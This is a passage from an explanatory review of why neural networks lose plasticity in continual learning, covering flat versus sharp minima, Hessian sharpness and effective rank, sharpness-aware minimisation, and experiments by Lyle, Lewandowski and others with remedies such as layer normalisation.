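# Whether flat minima keep neural networks able to learn new data

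## Plasticity, flat minima and how each is measured

Loss of plasticity is the decline, during training, in a neural network's ability to learn from new data. It appears mostly when the data or the desired outputs change during training, as they do when a program learns a game from its own improving play. Training one network on a sequence of tasks, or on data whose distribution changes, is called continual learning. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a rule called the optimiser changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Researchers disagree about why plasticity declines. One family of explanations concerns the geometry of the loss, particularly whether the weights have settled in a flat region or a steep-sided one.

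Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) show the effect in a small experiment in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*. They took 1,280 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained a network on these labels for 200 epochs (passes through all the images), then repeatedly reshuffled the labels and continued training from the existing weights. The labellings are all equally hard, and a network with new random weights can reach a low error on any of them in 200 epochs. Networks with ReLU units, a common type, did so on the first few labellings, but their error then rose from task to task until they did worse than a network with no non-linear units, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes.

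Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on 5,000 MNIST images and saw a more abrupt failure. With the default settings of Adam, a widely used optimiser, the network could no longer fit a set of labels that a fresh network fits perfectly. The cause was Adam's running averages. When the labels change, the gradient suddenly grows, but Adam's estimate of its usual size lags behind, so the next steps are far too large. Changing two of Adam's settings fixed the problem. Some failures to learn therefore have little to do with whether minima are flat or sharp, and experiments on the loss landscape have to rule them out.

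### Fitting, generalising, remembering

Training on shuffled labels tests only trainability, the ability to fit new training data. The labels follow no pattern, so the network can only memorise them, and what it memorises doesn't help it classify unseen images.

Generalising from new data is separate from trainability, the ability to fit that data, and the standard example is the warm start. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), for instance, trained ResNet-18, a moderate-sized image classifier, on 10% of the training images for 1,000 epochs and then on the full set. Ash and Adams, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), had found that a warm start helps when labelled data are scarce but reduces accuracy on unseen images when data are plentiful. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that modern networks generally still fit their training data after a warm start,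 and that methods that made the training loss fall faster did not improve accuracy on unseen images.

Forgetting is the rise in loss on old data after training on new data, and stability is its absence. Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, give the example of a spam filter that must keep adapting because the vocabulary of spam changes. A filter that learns this year's spam and then lets last year's through has forgotten. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, list four possible outcomes when a network meets a new task: it may learn the task and lose the old ones, keep the old ones and fail to learn, do both well, or do both badly. Plasticity and stability can pull against each other, since weights that move freely to fit new data may also move away from what the old data required. For a language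 model, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measures plasticity by the loss on the fine-tuning data (a smaller body of text for further training) and stability by how well the model preserves its loss on the original training text.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some researchers use "plasticity" to mean the ability to generalise, and others the ability to fit a training set. In the broad sense, which covers both, plasticity is a network's ability to reduce its loss on new data or targets, starting from its current weights, with a given optimiser and number of steps. This includes trainability, which concerns the training data, but not forgetting.

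### Measuring plasticity

Lyle and colleagues turned the broad idea into a formula. Let θₜ stand for the network's weights at time t. Let O be an optimiser with a fixed budget of steps, and let ℓ be a new objective, drawn at random from a collection of them. Running O on ℓ from θₜ gives new weights θₜ′ = O(θₜ, ℓ). The plasticity at time t is then

P(θₜ) = b − E[ ℓ(θₜ′) ]

where E is the average over the random objectives and b is a baseline, the loss that some trivial predictor would reach. The change in plasticity since the start of training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀). The baseline cancels in this difference, so its value does not affect the result.

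The random objectives are probe tasks, which the network doesn't need for its real job. Lyle and colleagues built theirs from the outputs of a second, random network. They multiplied those outputs by 100,000 and took the sine, which makes the targets look almost random, then added the trained network's mean prediction so that a fresh network would have no advantage. Every 5,000 steps they paused the main training, copied the weights, trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten such targets, recorded the final losses and discarded the copy. Suppose the targets have a variance of 0.5, which is the loss from always predicting their mean. A fresh network that ends a probe at a loss of 0.05 has a plasticity of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. If the same network ends a probe at 0.30 after long training, its plasticity has fallen by 0.25 to 0.20.

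Because the formula includes the optimiser and the budget, it measures what a particular training procedure can achieve from these weights. Capacity is the range of functions that the network could represent. A network with a billion weights may have enormous capacity and still learn nothing, because its units have saturated and pass on no gradient. The formula also depends on the targets used as a probe. Lyle and colleagues acknowledged that other targets might give different results, but preferred random ones as the most neutral guess about what a network may have to learn next.

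Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, showed how much a network's ability to learn can depend on the task. They constructed a two-layer network whose hidden layer outputs zero for two of its possible inputs. On a task where only those two inputs have non-zero labels, gradient descent never changes the weights, whatever the step size. If the network is instead randomly initialized and sufficiently wide, gradient descent removes nearly all of the loss on this task in a single step, with high probability.

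Other researchers measure plasticity differently, and their numbers are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues use the *k*-step gain, the fraction of the starting loss that disappears after *k* gradient steps. A fall from 2.0 to 1.0 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 both count as a gain of one half, so a network that starts close to the solution doesn't look rigid just because it has little loss left to remove. Lewandowski and colleagues track the error at the end of each task and speak of lost plasticity when it rises from task to task. They avoid the average error over the whole task because error jumps at every switch of task, which can look like lost plasticity even when the final error stays constant. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the long-trained network's loss on the latest task and subtract the loss that a fresh network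 reaches with the same optimiser. This comparison is the most natural reading of "loss of plasticity", since it separates a network that has deteriorated from a task that is hard for any network.

The task sequences vary as well. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, describe the two most popular. Random image labelling keeps the same images but assigns them new random labels for each task. Random pixel permuting keeps the labels but rearranges the pixels for each task, using the same new arrangement for every image. The number of training steps per task also varies widely, even within one set of benchmarks. The suite in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) allows 30,000 steps for each of 50 random-label tasks, but only 120 for each of 500 tasks that use pairs of photograph classes from ImageNet. A method may help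 with one budget and not with the other. Liu and Mou also found that networks lost much less plasticity when each task blended gradually into the next, so sequences with abrupt switches may overstate plasticity loss for data that drift slowly.

### The loss landscape, the Hessian and sharpness

For a fixed dataset and objective, the loss is a function of the weights alone. This function is called the loss landscape, where each setting of the weights is a location and the loss there is its height. Training moves the weights downhill. A minimum is a point from which no small movement leads lower.

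A bowl with two weights, *u* and *v*, is enough to define the terms. Let the loss be

L(u, v) = ½ (100u² + v²)

The minimum lies at *u* = *v* = 0. Moving 0.1 along *u* raises the loss by 0.5, while moving 0.1 along *v* raises it by 0.005. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For this bowl it has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Those two numbers are its eigenvalues, and each gives the curvature in one direction. A real network's Hessian has millions of rows and columns, one of each per weight, but its eigenvalues still measure curvature. The loss curves steeply in directions with eigenvalues far above zero and hardly at all in directions with eigenvalues near zero. Near weights *w* with gradient *g*, a small movement δ changes the loss by approximately g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian.

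Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is 100 for this bowl. A flat minimum is one with low sharpness. Some researchers use related measures instead. Sharpness depends partly on how the network is parameterized, which complicates comparisons between networks.

The bowl also shows why curvature affects learning. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies *u* by (1 − 100η) and *v* by (1 − η) at every step. If η exceeds 0.02, *u* overshoots the minimum by more each time and training diverges, so the steep direction limits the step size for every direction. With η = 0.01, *u* reaches the minimum in one step, but *v* still has 37% of its distance to go after 100 steps. If the curvature along *v* shrinks from 1 to 0.001, *v* covers only about a thousandth of its distance in 100 steps of the same size. Learning along *v* has almost stopped, although the sharpness is still 100.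 Real landscapes are not bowls, and a slope can lead downhill without any curvature, so this arithmetic is only a guide.

Lewandowski and colleagues point out that when the data change, the loss landscape can change even though the weights have not. After a network has fitted one labelling, its weights are at a minimum for the old labels but on some slope or plateau for the new ones. The flatness of the old minimum is therefore a different quantity from the curvature at the start of the new task.

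### Where the interest in flat minima came from

The idea of seeking flat minima predates modern deep learning and did not concern changing data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of weights where the error stays roughly constant, and they developed it at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They argued that weights at a flat minimum can be written with fewer digits than weights at a sharp one, where a small rounding error raises the loss, so the network has a shorter description. By the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest adequate account of the data, this simpler network should overfit less and so generalise better.

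Their algorithm looks for the largest box around the weights within which the network's outputs barely change. In one test, they trained ten pairs of networks on 200 data points. Because the data were noisy, even the best possible classifier would misclassify 9.27% of cases. Ordinary training produced error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, compared with at most 0.25 points for the flat-minimum search.

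Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues brought the idea back to prominence in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), which studied why networks generalise worse when each training step uses a large batch of examples. They trained six networks with 256 examples per step, and again with a tenth of the training set per step. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but the large-batch networks scored between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points lower on test data. To compare the minima, they searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss and recorded the relative rise, which is closely tied to the largest Hessian eigenvalue. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, this measure was about 29 after small-batch training and about 707 after large-batch training. They argued that small batches give noisy gradients, which knock the weights out of narrow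 valleys and let them settle only in wide ones.

The evidence was correlational, and others soon contested its interpretation. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer et al., 2017) attributed the generalization gap to the smaller number of updates in large-batch training. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), Hoffer and colleagues closed the gap by adjusting that number. By 2017, though, researchers were already aiming for flat minima.

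### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, supplied a practical way to aim for it. Ordinary training minimises L(w), the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

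Foret and colleagues add a standard penalty on the size of the weights to this worst nearby training loss. They motivate the objective with a theorem that, with high probability, the loss on unseen data is at most the worst nearby training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ.

Finding the true worst point at every step would cost too much, so SAM estimates it from the slope. One update has four steps:

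1. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss at the current weights *w*, on a batch of examples.
2. Step uphill by a distance ρ along the gradient, to the point w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute a second gradient, g′, at that point on the same batch.
4. Return to *w* and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient: w − ηg′.

SAM computes two gradients per update where ordinary training computes one, so each step takes roughly twice as much compute. Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default. SAM leaves out a second-order term that an exact derivation would include, and restoring the term made results worse in their initial experiment.

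In an example with a single weight x, one valley has the loss 50x² and another has ½x². Both reach zero at the bottom, so ordinary training does not favor either. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby loss is 0.125 at the bottom of the steep valley and 0.00125 at the bottom of the shallow one, so SAM favors the shallow one. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in a hundred classes, SAM lowered the test error of one standard network from 18.8% to 16.5%, even though Foret and colleagues trained the competing method for twice as many epochs.

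Koster and Kukla give two reasons why people applied the idea to changing data. First, Lyle and colleagues had reported that the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows during training on a changing objective. Second, a minimum that generalises well from its own data might also be a better starting point for learning the next task. The second reason is a conjecture that Koster and Kukla's own tests did not support.

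### Three views of the matter

Lyle and colleagues argue that training on changing targets makes the loss landscape of later tasks sharper, so the optimiser's progress on them is slow and erratic. The remedy is to keep the landscape smooth, for example with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations to a standard mean and variance. SAM could plausibly serve the same purpose.

Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a network stops learning when, at the start of a new task, too few directions have enough curvature for gradient descent to make progress. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) report that most Hessian eigenvalues shrink to near zero before the network fails to learn, and they call this shrinking spectral collapse. Sharpness cannot detect it, because landscapes with the same sharpness can have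 different numbers of usable directions. A landscape with ten eigenvalues of 1 is as sharp as one with a single eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0.001, but the first has ten usable directions and the second has one. A landscape can also be sharp yet flat in most directions. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions.

Others think flatness protects old knowledge but doubt that it helps a network learn new data. Fitting new data moves the weights, and in the bowl a movement of 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5 along a direction of curvature 100 but by only 0.005 along one of curvature 1. This calculation doesn't show how fast the new loss will fall. *Beyond Sharpness* (2026) reviews and extends a strand of continual-learning research that steers training towards flatter minima.

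The views differ first on what to measure. If a network's ability to learn depends on the largest eigenvalue, lowering that eigenvalue should help. If it depends on the number of curved directions, an optimiser that flattens the landscape could do harm. Much also depends on whether the old loss or the new one is flat. The views also differ on cause. Sharpness may grow alongside some other change that does the damage, such as growing weights, in which case an optimiser that lowers sharpness will not improve plasticity. Finally, they differ on which ability improves when a network trained for flatness copes better with new data. A fine-tuned language model can do better because it learned more from the new text, or because it learned the same amount and forgot less of the old.

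## The view that a smoother loss landscape keeps a network able to learn

Lyle and colleagues started the argument over loss landscapes in 2023. They had traced one kind of failure to Adam's lagging averages, but networks also lost plasticity when the optimiser stayed stable. They attributed this second kind of failure to the sharper landscape of later tasks, so they looked for designs that keep it smooth.

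They worked mainly in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Their agents were deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A DQN takes in an observation, such as a game screen, and estimates the total future reward from each available action, giving later rewards less weight. The training target for an estimate is the reward just received plus the highest estimate for the next state, which comes from an older copy of the network. The training program periodically updates that copy, so the targets keep changing even if the game and the observations stay the same.

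### Curvature and the step size

As in the bowl with two weights, a gradient step of size η multiplies the error (the distance from the minimum) by 1 − ηλ in a direction of curvature λ. With a step size of 0.01, a curvature of 50 gives a factor of 0.5, which halves the error at every step. A curvature of 150 gives −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it, and training still converges. A curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so an error of 0.1 becomes −0.15, then 0.225, and after ten steps about 5.8. The factor reaches −1 when λ equals 2/η, which is 200 here. Gradient descent on a quadratic bowl diverges if any curvature exceeds this limit.

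A smaller step size avoids divergence but slows progress in directions with less curvature. If the step size is cut from 0.01 to 0.004 to suit a curvature of 250, halving the error along a direction of curvature 1 takes about 173 steps instead of 69. Researchers measure plasticity over a fixed number of steps, so slower progress counts as lost plasticity.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that real networks can keep training after they cross the limit. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at every step, and tracked the sharpness. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising, which they call progressive sharpening. In one image classifier, trained with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. At ordinary step sizes, the sharpness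 climbed to 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. In a run with a step size of 0.01, the weights began swinging back and forth along the steepest direction once the sharpness passed the limit of 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then resumed falling unevenly. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

Ordinary training on a fixed task can therefore raise sharpness to a limit set by the step size. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size partway through training, which raised the limit from 200 to 300, sharpness immediately began to climb towards the new limit. But high sharpness does not by itself stop a network from learning, and a network at the edge of stability often learns faster than one kept below it. In one comparison, training took 3,700 iterations with a step size small enough to keep sharpness under the limit and 1,000 with a larger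 one.

The limit also doesn't apply in every setting. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes 2/η as a universal threshold for full-batch gradient descent, but Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness did not level off at that value when they trained on small batches. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), progressive sharpening occurs only if a network's sharpness starts below the level at which it would settle and the effective learning rate (the step size relative to the size of the weights) leaves room for sharpness to rise.

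Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023), in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same behaviour in agents that play simplified Atari games. They used gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the fraction carried over. DQN agents that learned from a fixed store of recorded play reached the limit and fluctuated around it. For an agent that learned from its own changing experience, the largest eigenvalue levelled off below the limit, but the loss still became unstable. The limit therefore does not fully explain instability in this kind of online learning, where plasticity matters most.

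### Gradients that conflict

Learning can also slow down because the gradients of different training examples point in different directions. Suppose two examples have the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), both of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so a small step against either gradient alone raises the loss on the other example. Their average is (0.1, 0.3). At the same small learning rate, a step against this average lowers each loss by about a tenth as much as it would if the two gradients were identical.

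Lyle and colleagues call this conflict "interference". To measure it, they compute a gradient for each example in a sampled batch, then the cosine between every pair of gradients. Many negative cosines mean that the network cannot improve on some examples without getting worse on others. Large positive cosines between nearly all pairs can also be a bad sign. Klein and colleagues explain that a step for one example then changes the outputs for nearly all of them in the same way, so the network has difficulty telling its inputs apart.

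Wang and colleagues constructed an extreme case of gradient conflict, a small two-class classifier whose per-example gradients cancel exactly. Full-batch gradient descent never moves its weights, whatever the step size, so the loss stays at log 2 (about 0.69), the loss from giving both classes equal probability on every input. Small-batch training could still move the weights, because the gradients within a small batch need not cancel.

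### Gradient descent against a random walk

Researchers have spent decades tuning the random initial weights of networks to make learning easy, so moving away from them in any direction might reduce plasticity. To separate this possibility from the effect of training, Lyle and colleagues started two copies of a network from the same weights. They trained one copy with gradient descent on a DQN's changing targets, using MNIST digits as observations. At every update, they moved the other copy in a random direction by the same distance as the corresponding gradient step.

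They then compared the loss landscapes around the two copies for a probe task, which was to shift each of the network's current predictions by a random amount. They did not use the Hessian of the main training loss, because it would differ between the two copies for trivial reasons.

The largest eigenvalue of the probe Hessian rose in both the copy trained by gradient descent and the copy moved at random, so some of the sharpening comes just from leaving the starting point. But the outlying eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent, and only gradient descent produced negative interference. Training left the network less able to learn arbitrary new targets than random movement of the same length did.

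This is the most direct evidence that training itself damages the landscape, but it comes from one simple task. It compares landscapes without showing how much each change in curvature or interference slows later learning.

### Rival explanations and the shape of failure

Other researchers had proposed simpler causes of plasticity loss, including weight growth, a fall in feature rank and the spread of dead units. When feature rank falls, the last hidden layer represents its inputs with fewer independent directions. Dead units output zero for every input and pass back no gradient.

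Lyle and colleagues tested these ideas on 128 DQN agents. The agents saw images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and chose one of ten actions. In the simplest task, an action earned a reward of 1 if it matched the image's class. A second task used random labels, and a third rewarded only one of the ten classes and let the agent's actions influence which image came next. The agents also differed in optimiser and random seed. During training, Lyle and colleagues recorded the suspected causes and measured plasticity with the random-target probes.

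They reasoned that a real cause should have the same relationship with plasticity in every setting, and none of the candidates did. Larger weights accompanied greater plasticity loss in the CIFAR-10 tasks but slightly less in the MNIST tasks. The correlation between plasticity and the rank of the weight matrices also changed sign between image sets. For feature rank and inactive units, the sign depended on how the task assigned rewards. The correlations were weak where they existed, and many tasks had none.

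This test can rule out a quantity as the single explanation for all plasticity loss, but it cannot show that the quantity never contributes to it. Lyle and several of the same co-authors made a similar point about weight growth a year later, in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. They trained various networks for 15 million steps on CIFAR-10 with repeatedly re-randomised labels, and the weights grew in every architecture that lost plasticity. In networks without normalisation, the growth soon levelled off because saturated units pass back no gradient to enlarge the weights further. A badly damaged network can therefore end up with smaller weights than a healthier one, even if weight growth contributed to the damage.

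The 2023 study also examined how the networks failed. A network trapped in a poor minimum would improve quickly on a probe task and then stop at a high loss, while a network on a loss landscape that is hard to optimize would improve slowly throughout. Lyle and colleagues plotted probe-task learning curves for copies of a convolutional network, a type suited to images, taken at different points in its main training. Early copies quickly reached a low loss. The later the copy, the more slowly it improved, but the curves did not level off at higher losses, so the problem was slow progress rather than a poor minimum.

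The later curves were also more erratic, and the loss sometimes rose even on the batch just used to compute the gradient. A short enough step against a batch's gradient always lowers the loss on that batch, so a rise suggests that the step was too long for the curvature, although momentum can also cause a rise. There was also interference between batches, so both curvature and interference may have contributed.

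### Which remedies helped

If a rough loss landscape makes a network less able to learn, methods that smooth it should work better than other methods. Lyle and colleagues compared several methods on four architectures: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a small transformer. They trained each network on the image-based tasks for 100 rounds of 1,000 steps and measured how much its probe loss had risen by the end.

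Some of the methods act on the weights. One re-initialises the last layer whenever the training program refreshes the older copy of the network. Shrink-and-perturb multiplies all weights by a small number and adds new random weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, and spectral normalisation limits how much a layer can stretch its inputs.

Layer normalisation and two-hot targets instead change how the network computes or represents its outputs. Two-hot encoding turns predicting a number into classification. If the classes are whole numbers, for example, a target of 3.2 becomes a probability of 0.8 on 3 and 0.2 on 4. The network then trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

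In *XQC*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) give a reason why two-hot targets might make optimisation easier. When the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the prediction is as large as the error, so predicting 0 for a target of 100 produces a gradient of 100. With cross-entropy, the corresponding gradient never exceeds √2 (about 1.41).

Layer normalisation, two-hot targets and resets of the last layer all reduced plasticity loss. Shrink-and-perturb, weight decay and resetting only the optimiser's stored averages did not. Lyle and colleagues concluded that architectures that smooth the landscape preserve plasticity best, in some cases better than resetting the last layer. They also measured sharpness in convolutional networks that predicted numbers directly. It rose during training without layer normalisation and stayed stable with it, and the difference was greater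 for networks with larger outputs.

Two-hot targets sometimes made the agent's behaviour less stable and needed very different optimiser settings. Cross-entropy does not guarantee low sharpness either. Iordan and colleagues also tested C51, a relative of DQN that trains with cross-entropy. When it learned from its own play, its largest eigenvalue rose far above the stability limit, and it was harder to train than DQN.

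Larger networks lost less plasticity. But even when Lyle and colleagues widened a convolutional network until it filled the memory of a single graphics processor, it lost some plasticity on these simple tasks.

They then tried layer normalisation on 57 Atari games, a standard reinforcement learning benchmark. They added it after each hidden layer of a double DQN, a common variant of DQN, changed nothing else, and trained for 200 million frames per game with three random seeds. Scores improved across the benchmark. The gains were often large in games where the original network had an ill-conditioned Hessian (a wide spread of curvatures) or nearly parallel gradients for different examples.

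Lyle and colleagues caution that the improvement "cannot be definitively attributed to a reduction in plasticity loss". Cause is also unclear in the gradient tables. In the game Freeway, every run that made progress had developed distinct gradients for different examples, while the runs that never improved kept nearly parallel ones. The parallel gradients might have prevented progress, or they might merely have accompanied the lack of it.

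### Putting curvature to the same test

Lyle and colleagues ruled out weight size, feature rank and inactive units as explanations by plotting each against plasticity across the 128 agents, but they did not run this test on curvature. The case for curvature rests on the random-walk experiment, the learning curves and the success of smoothing methods. In their Atari experiments, they found no obvious correlation between an agent's Hessian eigenvalues and its score.

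Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025), in *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, later trained two networks with leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small signal where ordinary ReLU units output zero. The networks used different settings for those units. Sharpness rose in both, but only one suffered a catastrophic loss of trainability. By the standard that Lyle and colleagues applied to weight growth, rising sharpness is not a sufficient explanation either, though it may also contribute in some cases.

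Baveja and colleagues propose that a network's ability to keep learning depends on how much the sharpness fluctuates. They measure this as the variance of recent sharpness values divided by their mean, after adjusting for Adam's step sizes. In networks with weight decay, this measure rose before accuracy collapsed.

They combined the measure with an estimate of gradient noise to set a maximum safe step size for each layer, and tested the resulting schedule on 40 successive random labellings of MNIST. With weight decay and Adam's usual step size, accuracy fell to chance, but with the schedule it kept improving. This supports the idea that a network fails when its steps are too long for the landscape, although the schedule worked by shortening the steps rather than by smoothing the landscape. Curvature alone was also not enough, since with another form of weight regularisation, a schedule that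 used only the volatility measure did worse than no schedule.

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* traces much of the original 2023 effect to an earlier cause, the size of the targets. In the image tasks, the best estimate of future reward is a constant of about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step's reward, plus a small value that depends on the image. With γ = 0.99 the constant is about 100, so the targets drift upwards as the agent learns. To isolate this drift, Lyle and co-authors trained networks on unchanging data, using random targets with a fixed offset. Networks trained with larger offsets were worse at fitting new targets later. Layer normalisation reduced the damage but did not always remove it, while two-hot targets appeared to remove it completely in the agent with γ = 0.99.

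The same work found that weight size tends to correlate with sharpness, so sharpness may partly reflect growth in the weights. It also tested methods that act on the landscape more directly, including a penalty on large gradients and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of curvature. Some helped on some tasks, but none consistently beat layer normalisation combined with weight decay. In 2023 tests, weight decay alone had not helped. The success of the combination is easier to explain if several separate problems need separate remedies than if curvature is their common cause.

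The success of layer normalisation does not prove that smoothness is responsible either. Klein and colleagues list several other effects: it keeps the inputs to each unit in a useful range, revives dead units, limits large gradients and changes the effective learning rate as the weights grow. The PLASTIC algorithm for game-playing agents uses SAM, which targets sharpness more directly.

Palenicek and colleagues give stronger evidence that the landscape matters. They computed Hessians for twelve designs of a critic, the network that estimates future reward, which combined different normalisation methods, weight constraints and loss functions. They trained each design for a million steps to make a simulated dog trot, using five random seeds and measuring the Hessian 20 times per run. Designs with a smaller largest eigenvalue tended to earn more reward, as did designs with a smaller condition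 number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring signs). Cross-entropy gave better-conditioned landscapes than squared error, consistent with the benefit of two-hot targets seen in 2023.

Layer normalisation did not smooth the loss landscape in these experiments. Designs that used it developed large and growing outlying eigenvalues, while those that used batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations across a batch of examples, did not. When Palenicek and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation in their final algorithm, performance fell more than after any other change to its main components.

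These results measure reward on a single task, not the ability to fit new targets. The twelve designs also differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot show that curvature caused the differences in reward. The condition number grows when the largest eigenvalue rises or the smallest falls, so a high value can mean that some directions have become too steep or that others have become too flat.

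## The view that networks stop learning when too many directions go flat

In 2023, Lewandowski and colleagues attributed loss of plasticity to flat directions rather than steep ones. They looked for cases that simpler explanations could not account for, then checked whether the number of curved directions could.

### Counterexamples from four activation functions

They used their 1,280 MNIST images with repeatedly shuffled labels and varied only the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. They compared ReLU and leaky ReLU with tanh, which maps every input to a value between −1 and 1, and the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so leaves the network linear.

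Over 30 runs of each network, ReLU and leaky ReLU lost plasticity, while tanh and the identity kept fitting new labels. A linear network can manage this because a linear map from 784 pixels to ten classes has 7,840 free numbers, enough to fit 1,280 images. Each earlier explanation failed for at least one of the four networks:

| Proposed cause | Case that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Weight updates shrink | Updates grew in the leaky ReLU network, which lost plasticity |
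| Activity concentrates in a few units | It did not in the leaky ReLU network, which lost plasticity |
| Feature rank falls | It fell in the tanh network, which kept learning |
| Weights grow | They kept growing in the identity network, which kept learning, and levelled off in the ReLU network, which did not |

Feature rank was the most popular of these candidates, so Lewandowski and colleagues also tried to control it. They trained a leaky ReLU network with a penalty that pushes the last hidden layer towards full rank. Feature rank rose between the fifth and tenth tasks, but so did the error. When they ran the original experiment for more tasks, the tanh network also lost plasticity. Its feature rank stayed constant, but the rank of its Hessian fell.

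These counterexamples show that none of the four quantities explains every case. Weight growth, for example, may still contribute to the damage in ReLU networks.

### Counting the directions that still curve

Sharpness describes only the steepest direction, so Lewandowski and colleagues used the effective rank of the Hessian instead. They sorted its singular values, which for a Hessian are the sizes of its eigenvalues without their signs, from largest to smallest. The effective rank is the smallest number *j* for which

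(σ₁ + … + σⱼ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) > 0.99

where *d* is the number of weights. A landscape with one eigenvalue of 1 and nine of 0.001 has an effective rank of 1, because the first eigenvalue alone makes up 99.1% of the total. They measured this at the start of each task, after the data had changed but before the weights had.

The measure depends on the shape of the spectrum but not its scale. If every eigenvalue shrinks a thousandfold, the effective rank stays the same, even though gradient descent with the same step size becomes far slower.

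The Hessian is too large to compute for most networks. The one that they trained on the full MNIST tasks has about 335,000 weights, so its Hessian has more than 110 billion entries. They approximated it with gradients from individual examples. If gᵢ is the gradient for example *i*, the approximation is

H ≈ Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

With *M* examples, this large matrix has the same rank as the *M* × *M* table of dot products between pairs of gradients, which takes little computation. The rank cannot exceed *M*, so the method underestimates the number of curved directions. The researchers therefore reported the rank as a fraction of its maximum and looked only at how it changed.

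Lyle and colleagues had used essentially the same table to study conflicting gradients. Its rank is close to 1 when the gradients for nearly all examples are parallel, so a fall in rank shows that the gradients have become more alike. It shows a loss of curvature only as far as the approximation holds. A loss function that slopes without curving, for instance, has a nonzero gradient but a Hessian of zero.

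To check the approximation, they reduced the MNIST images to 36 numbers each and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. The approximation was accurate over the first few tasks, when the network was losing plasticity. It became less accurate later but still followed the overall trend.

They then trained networks on full-size benchmarks: MNIST with permuted pixels, MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels, and 500 two-class tasks from ImageNet. The relative rank at the start of each task tended to fall as the final error rose. Wider or deeper networks also lost plasticity, though later. Networks that trained for longer on each task lost it too, as did a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation.

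The count also helped explain why updates grew in the leaky ReLU network as it lost plasticity. Its gradients lay less within the few remaining curved directions than the ReLU network's gradients did, so its weights moved through more dimensions.

### Keeping the weights distributed as they were at the start

If training removes curvature that a fresh network has, keeping the weights similar to fresh ones may preserve it. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Regenerative regularisation, an earlier method, pulls each weight towards its own starting value, which stops the network from moving far. Lewandowski and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein regulariser, which preserves the distribution of weights in each layer but lets individual weights move. It sorts the current weights and the initial weights separately, then penalises the squared differences between values of the same rank:

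penalty = Σᵢ (θ₍ᵢ₎ − θ⁰₍ᵢ₎)²

where θ₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest current weight and θ⁰₍ᵢ₎ the *i*-th smallest initial one. Suppose three weights start at 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 and end at 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Regenerative regularisation gives a penalty of 0.38, before any scaling. The Wasserstein penalty is zero, because the sorted values are the same.

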